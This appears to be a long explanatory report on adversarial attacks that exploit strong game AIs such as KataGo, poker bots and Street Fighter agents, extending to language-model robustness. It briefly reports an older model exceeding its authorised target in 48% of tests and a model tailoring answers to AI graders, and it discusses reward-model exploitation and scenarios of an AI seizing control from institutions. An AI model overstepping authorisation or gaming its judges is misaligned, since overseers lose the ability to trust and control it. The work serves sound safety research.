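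Suppose that, against a certain opponent, a team wins 60% of its games if all five characters attack, 90% if all five defend, and 20% if they split up. If they all attack, any character that switches to defence alone reduces the team's chances from 60% to 20%. Attacking together is therefore an equilibrium among the characters, and training that adjusts one character at a time may stop there, even though the team would win 30 percentage points more often if all five defended. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy always has the best possible worst case, but this is not guaranteed when teammates choose their actions separately.

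Fictitious play may also never settle down in other kinds of game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, describes a 1964 example by Lloyd Shapley, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. With three players, play may never settle down even if the payoffs add up to zero, because we could make Shapley's game zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no choices and receives or pays the difference.

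The guarantees are weaker because separate decision-makers control the five characters. If a single controller moved all five, it would count as one player, and the two-player theory would apply again. Nobody has shown that this kind of coordination failure caused OpenAI Five's losses, and its lack of practice against opponents who avoid fights explains the ten-win streak at least as well.

### Which explanation fits Go?

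Nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo had a lasting weakness, and that its main problem was not forgetting old defences as it learned new ones. Such forgetting might have meant learning to guard rings in one corner of the board, then losing that skill while learning to guard another. KataGo did not forget its old defences, although it was still training on them. The attackers could also generally beat earlier versions of KataGo, even though games against those versions had dropped out of the attackers' training data.

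Those rounds were not ordinary self-play, however, and some weaknesses seem to change as KataGo trains. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on a very early network worked poorly against later ones. But the finished ring attack beat a much older network as well as the latest one. The evidence of forgetting is stronger in StarCraft II, where agents that trained only against their current selves often lost to their past versions.

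A shortage of relevant training positions explains the Go results better. Large rings of stones in danger of capture are rare in both human games and self-play, and networks trained on either misjudge them. KataGo's judgement improved after Wu added some of these positions to its training. Self-play makes the shortage hard to correct because a program that can't attack rings won't produce the games it needs to learn to defend them.

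But KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after training on many others, so coverage isn't the whole explanation. Wu's unconfirmed theory about double-counted liberties might explain why what KataGo learns about one kind of ring helps so little with the next.

There is also no proof that a different training method would have prevented the problem. To test this, researchers could train two similar networks with equal computing power, one by ordinary self-play and the other by a method that seeks out unfamiliar strategies. They would add no ring positions by hand to either network's training, and would then need to train a new attacker against each network.

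## Are the gaps as large in other games and under other training methods?

Researchers have found similarly large gaps in several other games, including contests between simulated robots, no-limit poker and a collectible card game. The clearest exception is two-player limit poker, which is small enough for a computer to work through completely. Training against a varied population of opponents seems to help, but nobody has shown that it closes the gaps in a large game. Most of the programs studied are champions among programs but may not surpass the best humans. Researchers also publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones.

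### Robots that fall over

The attack on KataGo had a forerunner in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, so it had more varied practice than a program that plays only its current self.

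Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it. They could observe the runner's actions but not the inside of its network. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one, and it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. To find out why, the team hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner a fixed, typical starting position instead of the blocker's real one:

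| Runner | Ordinary blocker's win rate | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | At most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost completely protected it from the adversary. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to win, since a blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of its games.

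The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did badly when both wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what they observe. Victims observed 24 numbers describing a humanoid opponent's joints and 15 describing a four-legged opponent's. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two body types, one of which is also much harder to knock over.

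Retraining the runner against the adversary gave much the same result as in Go. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because the second adversary had to interfere physically instead of just confusing the runner.

### When the stronger program is easier to exploit

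Timbers and colleagues designed their attack, which resembles the one on KataGo, to work in many games. They first tested it against players that move at random, and it achieved 100% of the best possible result in Go and Connect Four, 99% in the board game Scotland Yard, and 90% in limit poker and chess. A decent human would beat a chess player that moves at random almost every time, so this attack might well miss a weakness in a strong chess engine.

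They then attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go. One learned to predict the final result of each game, and the other learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them, but the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against it and 20% against the first. A developer who picked the winner of their head-to-head games would have chosen the version that was easier to exploit.

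Those figures also depended heavily on how the attacker was trained. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won far more often when they trained it in steps, starting against a version of AlphaZero that hardly searched. If they had stopped after the first experiment, AlphaZero would have looked far more robust than it was.

### Regret minimisation

Poker programs have long trained in a different way, through regret minimisation. After each round, a player works out its regret for every option, which is how much better that option would have done than the player's actual choice. The player then chooses options in proportion to their total regrets so far:

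probability of option a = R⁺(a) / sum of R⁺(b) over all options b

R⁺(a) is the total regret for a, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a player chooses rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses to paper, for a score of −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

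If both players do this for T rounds, and neither ends with a total regret above R for any option, their average strategies have an exploitability of at most R/T. Total regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so exploitability shrinks towards zero as T increases. As with fictitious play, the guarantee covers the average strategy, not the latest one.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, applies this rule at every decision point in a game. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point, ignoring the probability of the player's own choices. The player therefore keeps evaluating lines it has stopped playing.

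CFR addresses the problem that self-play has with positions it never reaches. In self-play, a Go program playing White might never make a certain strange move because it wrongly predicts that the follow-up attack would fail. Under CFR, White would keep evaluating the attack, find that it wins, and begin to make the strange move. Black would then learn to defend. This only works if there is enough computing power to do the calculation at all those decision points.

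### Limit and no-limit poker

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the calculation is just about feasible. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization, to produce a strategy so close to perfect that they call the game "essentially weakly solved". This took about 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Its exploitability, the average amount the best possible opponent would win from it, is just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of two forced bets that start each hand) per hand.

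No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶⁰. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a much smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a simple search they call local best response. It begins by treating every possible pair of cards in the opponent's hand as equally likely. Each time the opponent acts, it asks how often the program would have acted that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities. It then picks its own action by assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards:

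value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of raising by a = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Here c is the cost of calling, f is the chance the opponent folds to the raise, w is the chance of winning if play simply continues, and w′ is the chance of winning if the opponent doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, calling costs nothing, and w is 40%. Checking is then worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold half the time and w′ is 30%, betting is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5, so the search bets.

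Although it looks only one action ahead, this method won several big blinds per hand. Figures for Slumbot, which placed second in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, show how little the competition had revealed:

| Slumbot's opponent | Big blinds won per hand |
|---|---|
| The competition's winner | 0.01 |
| Local best response, only folding or calling | 0.52 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 0.76 |
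| Timbers and colleagues' learned attack | 1.26 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes, from the third betting round | 3.76 |
| Local best response, two bet sizes, from the third betting round | 4.02 |

A poker player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling found that every program they tested, including one that had nearly won the championship, would lose far more than that in the worst case. The learned attack played against a reconstruction of Slumbot, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

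The cause differs from the one in Go. Most of the exploitability came from grouping hands together, so that a program can't tell apart hands that call for different play. The limited choice of bet sizes mattered less. It is unclear whether people could use these weaknesses, because the search that finds them needs to know how the program would play every possible hand, and nobody demonstrated a method that a weak human could learn.

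Later no-limit programs did better. DeepStack, which beat professionals, works out a new strategy for the current part of the game as it plays instead of looking one up. Its developers ran local best response against it in 2017, and the search lost money. A more capable attack might still win. In the table, the result against Slumbot depended greatly on when the search was allowed to bet.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't try to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that takes the opponent's earlier hands into account. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, it won about one big blind per hand from a set of weak players, twice as much as a program trained only against strong versions of itself. It also stayed close to equilibrium play against strong opponents. In principle, though, an opponent could fake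 a weakness to draw such a program into a mistake.

### Stratego

Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces, is too large to compute a program's exploitability. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game through a form of self-play that steers towards an equilibrium, and in 2022 it reached third place in an online ranking of human players. Ataraxos, a 2025 program from another group that combines self-play with search, did much better, beating one of the world's best players. These results suggest that training for equilibrium play can produce very strong programs in large games with hidden information. But rankings and matches measure average-case strength, and Slumbot's results show that this may be a poor guide to the worst case.

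Li, Schultz and colleagues note that methods designed to minimise exploitability typically don't scale to games with very many possible actions. Programs for these games have to approximate, and the guarantees that hold for limit poker no longer fully apply.

### Training against a population

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general method for approaching an equilibrium without visiting every decision point. It builds up a population of strategies:

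1. Start with one or a few strategies.
2. Play them all against each other and record the average results.
3. Find the equilibrium of this small game, which is a mixture of the strategies in the population.
4. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture.
5. Add it to the population and return to step 2, stopping when no new strategy can beat the mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper, which beats it. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the population adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which nothing beats. Ordinary self-play could cycle through the three forever, but PSRO stops because it keeps the old strategies and mixes them.

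In a large game, step 4 is the step most likely to fail. Reinforcement learning may not find a strategy that beats the mixture even though one exists, just as an attack on a finished program may fail. The population may also need an enormous number of strategies. AlphaStar's league is similar, but it chooses opponents by win rate instead of calculating an equilibrium.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared several training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. They took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it and trained an exploiter against it. The figures are for agents that start on the left and right of the screen:

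| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in player only | Not rated | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the agent that trained against a single partner, so it should score about 97% in games between them. The exploiter's win rate was only two percentage points lower against the league agent, even though the league had trained for about 14 times as many steps. Training with a population made the agent much stronger in ordinary play but only slightly harder to exploit.

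People could exploit these agents too. The agents defended when a human attacked, but lost fairly consistently to simple tactics such as crouching in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

This is limited evidence, partly because the agents weren't especially strong. The game's built-in player had a higher rating than most of them. The test also used a single agent from each population, while PSRO, like fictitious play, gets its safety from the mixture. Li, Ding and colleagues' results therefore apply to developers who train a population and then release its best member, but they don't show how exploitable the whole mixture was.

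### Equal strength, unequal weakness

A recent measurement in the card game Legends of Code and Magic shows how far worst-case strength can differ between evenly matched programs. Players build decks and then fight with the cards they draw. ByteRL, the program that won the game's 2022 competition, plays without searching. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a rival that samples possible cards for the opponent, searches for a good plan for the whole turn, and evaluates the result with a neural network.

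Rubin repeated an attack on ByteRL that two other researchers had published in 2024, then used the same method on two versions of the new program. The last column is the attacker's average win rate once it had stopped improving:

| Program | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | About 50% | 90.1% |
| Search over 16 possible worlds | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search over 64 possible worlds | 56.6% | 69.3% |

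The first two programs are almost exactly equal in ordinary play, but the attacker did 28 points better against ByteRL than against the other. On the exploitability scale used earlier for Go, these results give lower bounds of about 0.80 for ByteRL and 0.24 for the other program.

This fits the evidence from Go that search makes a program harder to exploit. But the comparison favours the searching program, because Rubin let it see the attacker's deck list in these tests, which helps it play better. Rubin also ran only one attack on each program. The attacker did better against the version that searched more worlds, but this could easily be luck.

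### Finding bad positions automatically

Instead of training an opponent, researchers can search for positions that a program handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method for doing this, and applied it to TiZero, the first program to learn 11-a-side simulated football from scratch. TiZero trained through self-play with a hand-designed curriculum.

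MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and groups positions by which area the ball is in. It takes a position, changes it slightly, and compares how well TiZero and a second program do from there. If the second program does much better, TiZero has probably made an avoidable mistake. For each comparison program, MADRID keeps the position with the largest difference in each area, so it collects many different failures rather than variations on one.

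*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes flaws in TiZero, including poor finishing in front of goal and misjudging the offside rule. Many casual human players would avoid these mistakes. But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, so it doesn't show that an opponent could bring about these positions in a real match, which was the hard part of the ring attack in Go. The method would be most useful to developers, who could add the positions to training much as KataGo's creator added rings.

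### Chess

Chess should be a good place to find exploits because strong engines are free, far better than any human and in constant use. People have found some before. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in a very fast game by locking the position with pawns. Rybka evaluated its position as better and gave away material to avoid a draw.

No repeatable method for beating current chess engines, like the one found for KataGo, seems to be publicly known. This is evidence against every strong program having a gap as easy to exploit as KataGo's. One possible reason is that many chess engines check almost every reply for at least several moves ahead, so they are less likely to overlook a move because they initially rated it poorly. Chess also has nothing quite like a ring of stones that takes dozens of moves to surround.

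The evidence would be stronger if someone had tried and failed, on the scale of the Go experiments, to train an attacker that could beat a modern chess engine. Chess players use engines heavily, but this may be as poor a way to find weaknesses as professionals' use of KataGo was before the ring attack was discovered.

### Which attacks get into print?

A successful attack on a champion program is easier to publish than a failed one, which usually looks like the result of too little skill or computing power. Suppose researchers attack 100 programs and beat 40 of them. If they publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures, readers will see 36 successes and 12 failures, and may conclude that attackers can beat 75% of programs instead of 40%. Researchers also tend to choose games and programs in which they already suspect a weakness.

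Some of these studies are less open to this problem because they tested a whole group. Lisý and Bowling asked the makers of all three top programs in the 2016 competition to take part, and two were able to. Li, Ding and colleagues attacked agents from every training method they compared, and Gleave and colleagues reported the sumo matches in which their attack did poorly. Within these groups, attacks often succeeded, but not always.

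Failed attacks can also make the gaps look smaller than they are. Many probably fail because the attacker was too weak or stopped too soon. If Wang and colleagues had cancelled the run that produced the ring attack, KataGo might have been recorded as resisting a serious attempt.

Rubin's study offers a partial remedy. Before the main match against ByteRL, Rubin fixed the number of games at 10,000 so that nobody could stop the match when the results looked good. Before training an attacker, researchers could similarly announce the victim, the attacker's computing budget and the win rate that would count as success. A failed attack would then be worth reporting, because readers would know how hard the researchers had tried.

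## Do general-purpose AI models have gaps of the same kind?

General-purpose AI models have gaps, but it is unclear whether any are as easy to exploit as KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Carefully chosen inputs can still mislead language models, and in tests on smaller models, training against one attack gave little protection against a very different attack. But the newest models can work out unfamiliar rules while they play, which KataGo cannot do.

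### What carries over from Go

Arguments that AI could take control away from humans are mostly about general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, not game programs. The core of such a model is a large language model, a network that first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, solve problems and operate software.

Like KataGo, a general-purpose model judges situations using methods it learned from examples, and nobody has checked that those methods work in every case. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anyone looking for a mistake can keep testing the same network. Its training also covers only a small part of the inputs people could give it.

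But KataGo was trained only on Go, while a language model has learned from a huge range of text, possibly including explanations of the ring attack and how to stop it. A language model can also reason in words, so someone could tell it to watch the liberties of every ring, though it might not apply the advice well. KataGo can't be instructed this way and needs more training. However, a language model's reasoning comes from the same network as its immediate answers and may share their errors, much as KataGo's search relies on the value network that misevaluates rings.

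Developers also update general models often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on an earlier incident, that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Similarly, the original adversary stopped working against KataGo after KataGo trained on ring positions. In both cases the developers already knew what to fix, so the improvement is weak evidence about failures nobody has found yet.

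### Are larger models harder to mislead?

Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack against KataGo, has said the results made him think robustness improves less with scale than he had expected. There was already evidence that image classifiers become harder to fool when trained on more data.

Gleave and others at FAR AI then tested this in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An attack counted as successful if it made the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly before.

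Without any defensive training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size didn't seem to help. Giving the attacker more computing power, by contrast, raised its success rate smoothly.

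Howe and colleagues then trained the models against the attacks in repeated rounds, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a growing collection, and trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attacker's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of protection, but more computing power in total, because each round used more.

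The protection carried over to a weaker attack that the models had not trained on. When the original attack was slightly altered, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Against heavier alterations, training did not reliably protect models of any size. KataGo had similar trouble applying what it learned about one kind of ring to another. The larger models' advantage is encouraging, but it seems to disappear as attacks become less familiar.

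### How the two sides' costs grow

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. Call this A, and call the computing power spent on defensive training D. For a model of a given size, their trend lines have the form

A = k × D^s

where k and s are constants. If s were 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to spend twice as much. In the spam task, s was below 1 for every size of Pythia model they studied. Suppose that s is 0.5. A defender who spends 100 times as much then forces the attacker to spend only 10 times as much, and if both spend 100 times as much, the attacker gains ground.

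But k was higher for larger models. If that trend continues beyond the sizes studied, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it. The outcome depends on whether developers' gains from building larger models outweigh the attacker's advantage at each size, which can't be determined from this study.

The formula describes how the compute needed for attack and defense grows, not which currently needs more. Defense can take little compute. Before defensive training, an attack on the Pythia spam models succeeded about half the time using a millionth of their original training compute per input. After defensive training that used 0.001% of the original compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender uses this compute once, whereas the attacker in this study had to use compute for every new input. The ring attack on KataGo was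 harder to find, but people can reuse it with almost no additional compute.

These models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and classifying an email is far simpler than the work people now give AI agents. Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 models, which had already had safety training, could be made to answer harmful requests they had refused. In this test, the larger models resisted better. Developers of the leading models probably combine several defences, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs, which the study did not test.

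A 2025 study by Zaremba and others, cited by Howe and colleagues, suggests that language models also become more robust when they use more computing power to answer. Extra search visits have a similar but uneven effect on KataGo.

*Beyond the Board* argues that robustness should be even harder to achieve in more complicated settings, given how hard it has been in Go. A general model accepts a far wider range of inputs than a Go program, which gives an attacker more to try. But it also has more knowledge to draw on when something looks wrong, so it could be either harder or easier to make robust.

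### Learning rules that nobody explains

General models have recently become very good at adapting to unfamiliar situations. The best evidence comes from a set of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. The designers tried to make the games unlike existing ones. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

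A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so trying things at random scores badly. In March 2026 people could solve all the games, and the leading AI models scored below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly. The September figures below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
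|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | March | Below 1% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not given |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own software, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions.

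GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In one game it recorded where the controls were, how long each moving part was, and which changes to make in what order. ARC Prize had measured how many actions people typically need by testing about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

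Much of this depends on memory. With its reasoning setting turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

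This weakens any direct analogy with a frozen Go program. KataGo starts every game with the same weights and no memory of earlier games, so someone who beats it by capturing a ring of its stones can do the same again. A general model's weights are fixed too, but it can write down that a ring was captured, work out why, and play differently next time if it keeps the notes. An attacker who can start a new session without those notes faces the same model as before, and one with a private copy can practise on it indefinitely.

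ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly developers can close a gap. In March 2026, ordinary people could do its tasks but the best models could not. By September, one model had a nearly perfect score. KataGo, by contrast, had trained on ring positions for about a year by December 2023, and a new ring attack still beat it.

Some of the rise may come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes in its reasoning without being told about them. Developers can only train for gaps they know about, but a model that really learns new rules as it plays might cope with gaps nobody has found.

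### Why a perfect score is not a test against an opponent

ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent trying to make the player lose. The grid changes only when the player acts, and the rules stay the same. The games were chosen because humans could solve them, not because anyone had studied GPT-6.2 Astra to find what confuses it. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed goals and predictable mechanics, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

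The timing of feedback also matters. In a puzzle game, a player can try something, see that it doesn't work and try something else. In a ring attack, KataGo often detects the danger only just before the capture. Even a model that was excellent at learning from mistakes could lose such a game, because it would get no sign of a mistake until it was too late to recover. It might do better in the next game, but some decisions outside games are made only once.

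A score of 100% is also an average over a fixed set of games. It is good evidence of how the model would do on new games of the same kind, but not of how it would do on the worst game someone could design for it. To find out, researchers could freeze the model and search for games that people find easy and the model keeps losing, then check whether it still loses after being told what went wrong. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, calls the robustness of the model's ability the key question, and the test results don't contradict him on this point.

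### When the judge has the gap

A gap in an AI system may help people who want to defeat it. Gleave argues that gaps can also make AI more dangerous, because developers use learned judges to train other AI systems.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the judge, to predict these preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge stays fixed, the main model trains against it as the adversary trained against a fixed KataGo network. It makes a huge number of attempts, and training rewards whatever works. If some bad answers get higher scores than good ones, training will push the model towards them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, just as the adversary did not need to understand why KataGo misjudged rings.

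Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a gap in the judge and gets a higher score than any honest answer. If a system tries four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 0.04% chance of keeping one that exploits the gap. If it tries 100,000, the chance is above 99.99%. A judge that is almost always right can therefore be a poor optimization target for a system that tries enough answers.

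Howe and colleagues included two tasks close to this use, in which models learned to predict which answers people had judged more helpful or more harmless. These models also made mistakes when attacked.

One critic replied to Gleave that developers keep retraining the judge on new human preferences about the model's latest answers, which removes the latest exploit. On this view, gaps in the judge mean that developers need more human feedback, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to use feedback efficiently. The critic also doubted that occasionally learning to exploit a judge would do lasting damage to how a model behaves elsewhere.

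Gleave largely accepts this for ordinary training with human feedback. If that training fails, he expects the model to go from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. Developers can also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how hard it searches for exploits. But he thinks the amount of feedback needed could grow very steeply for some tasks, and that companies might then settle for less reliable measures of success.

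He is more worried about work that people can't judge for themselves, such as a long proof or a large and unfamiliar program. Developers hope AI systems will help people assess such work, but if those systems have gaps, people may not notice when the main model exploits one. He suggests training the assessing systems to answer "I don't know" when an input looks strange, so that people could examine those cases more carefully. This is probably easier than making the systems right about everything, but recognising inputs designed to mislead is an unsolved problem.

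The Go experiments support parts of both positions. Retraining KataGo removed each attack in turn, as the critic would expect, but then a new one appeared. However, the researchers always knew when an attack had worked, because every game of Go has a winner. The critic's answer is convincing when people can recognise a bad result about as reliably as they can in Go, but much less convincing when they have to rely on the judge to identify one.

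There are hints that current models tailor their answers to the judges that score them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's impression, drawn partly from other users' reports. It fits Gleave's argument, but a model could also misread what users want for reasons unrelated to a flawed judge.

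## What would such gaps mean for an AI opposed by human institutions?

Such gaps would give people some hope of stopping an AI that was better than them at strategy. How much hope would depend mainly on how many attempts they got. The program that found KataGo's blind spot played about a million games against a copy of KataGo and could lose without consequence. A government trying to stop an AI from seizing control might get only a few attempts, and the AI could learn from each one. Human institutions also have gaps, and AI systems are getting good at finding them.

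### The hopeful argument

The results in Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 suggest an argument for optimism about a conflict between an AI and human institutions, such as governments, armies and companies:

1. Very strong strategists have gaps.
2. Opponents who adapt find those gaps.
3. Human institutions are opponents who adapt.
4. So an AI could be a much better strategist than the institutions opposing it and still lose.

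The conclusion is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible, since Pelrine beat a far stronger player by capturing rings of its stones. But the argument is comforting only if the AI would probably lose, which the three premises don't establish. People would have to find the gap in time, and exploiting it would have to settle the conflict. Losing a large ring usually settles a game of Go, but an AI that lost access to one company's computers might still be running on another's.

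### Do strong strategists always have gaps?

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have weak spots but didn't know how hard they would be to find. Gleave recalls that about half the people who commented on the plan thought the team was very unlikely to succeed, the other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed, and both groups were usually very confident.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) had already proposed a similar "Achilles Heel hypothesis" for AI in general, that even a superintelligent system may have stable delusions that lead it to make obviously irrational decisions when it faces an adversary. Casper takes the candidate delusions from puzzles in decision theory, not from experiments on strong programs, so the paper shows what such a weakness might look like but doesn't measure how common it is.

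Casper also discusses how someone might implant such a weakness in a system. Whoever did this would not have to search for a gap later, but they would have to hide the weakness from the AI and from anyone who might misuse it, and hope that further training didn't remove it.

A strong chess engine can have gaps that are of little use to its opponents. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish, a leading engine, misjudges because it fails to detect that its extra material will never produce a win. When it steps through its own suggested moves, its evaluation soon falls to a draw. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does no better. Stockfish still easily beats every human, and the post concludes that an AI could take over the world without beating people at every task.

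The first premise therefore has to be about gaps that opponents can reach and that make the program lose. KataGo had such a gap, but we don't know whether an AI capable of threatening governments would have one, especially since general-purpose models can already learn unfamiliar rules as they play.

### How did opponents find the gaps?

The circumstances in which people found gaps in game programs were mostly favourable to the attackers:

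| Program and gap | Who found it | Games played first | Access | Could the program change meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo: rings of stones | An algorithm | About a million | A copy to query at will | No |
| AlphaStar: repeated raids | MaNa, a top professional | Five, all against other versions | Ordinary play | Not during the game |
| One-against-one Dota 2 bot: early magic wand | Pajkatt, a professional | Fewer than 27 by all the professionals | Ordinary play | Yes, its developers retrained it afterwards |
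| One-against-one Dota 2 bot: luring its troops away | Members of the public | At most about 1,000 by everyone | Ordinary play | Not reported |
| OpenAI Five: avoiding fights | One team in the Arena | At most about 7,250 by all teams | Ordinary play and tips from others | No |

KataGo is the worst case for the second premise. In its first three years of public use, people adapted to it mostly by learning from it. The gap became known only when a team set out to find one and had a copy of KataGo to practise on.

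MaNa needed only a few games, which is much more encouraging, but we can't tell from his single win whether the raids would have worked ten times in a row.

Of these programs, only the bot that OpenAI retrained is known to have changed in response to its opponents. An AI in a real conflict might retrain itself after a loss, or at least keep notes on what went wrong.

### How many attempts would people get?

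Suppose that one new strategy in 200 would defeat a certain AI, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (199/200)^n

If each independent attempt to exploit an AI's weaknesses has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% with ten attempts and 99.3% with 1,000, even though the AI's weaknesses are the same.

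In a game, a player who loses can start again. In a conflict with an AI, a failed attempt might let it destroy the means of making another. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt is the last one people get. Even if they would otherwise never run out of attempts, their overall chance of success is

s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

With s at one in 200, the result depends very heavily on q:

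| Chance that a failure is final | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 33% |
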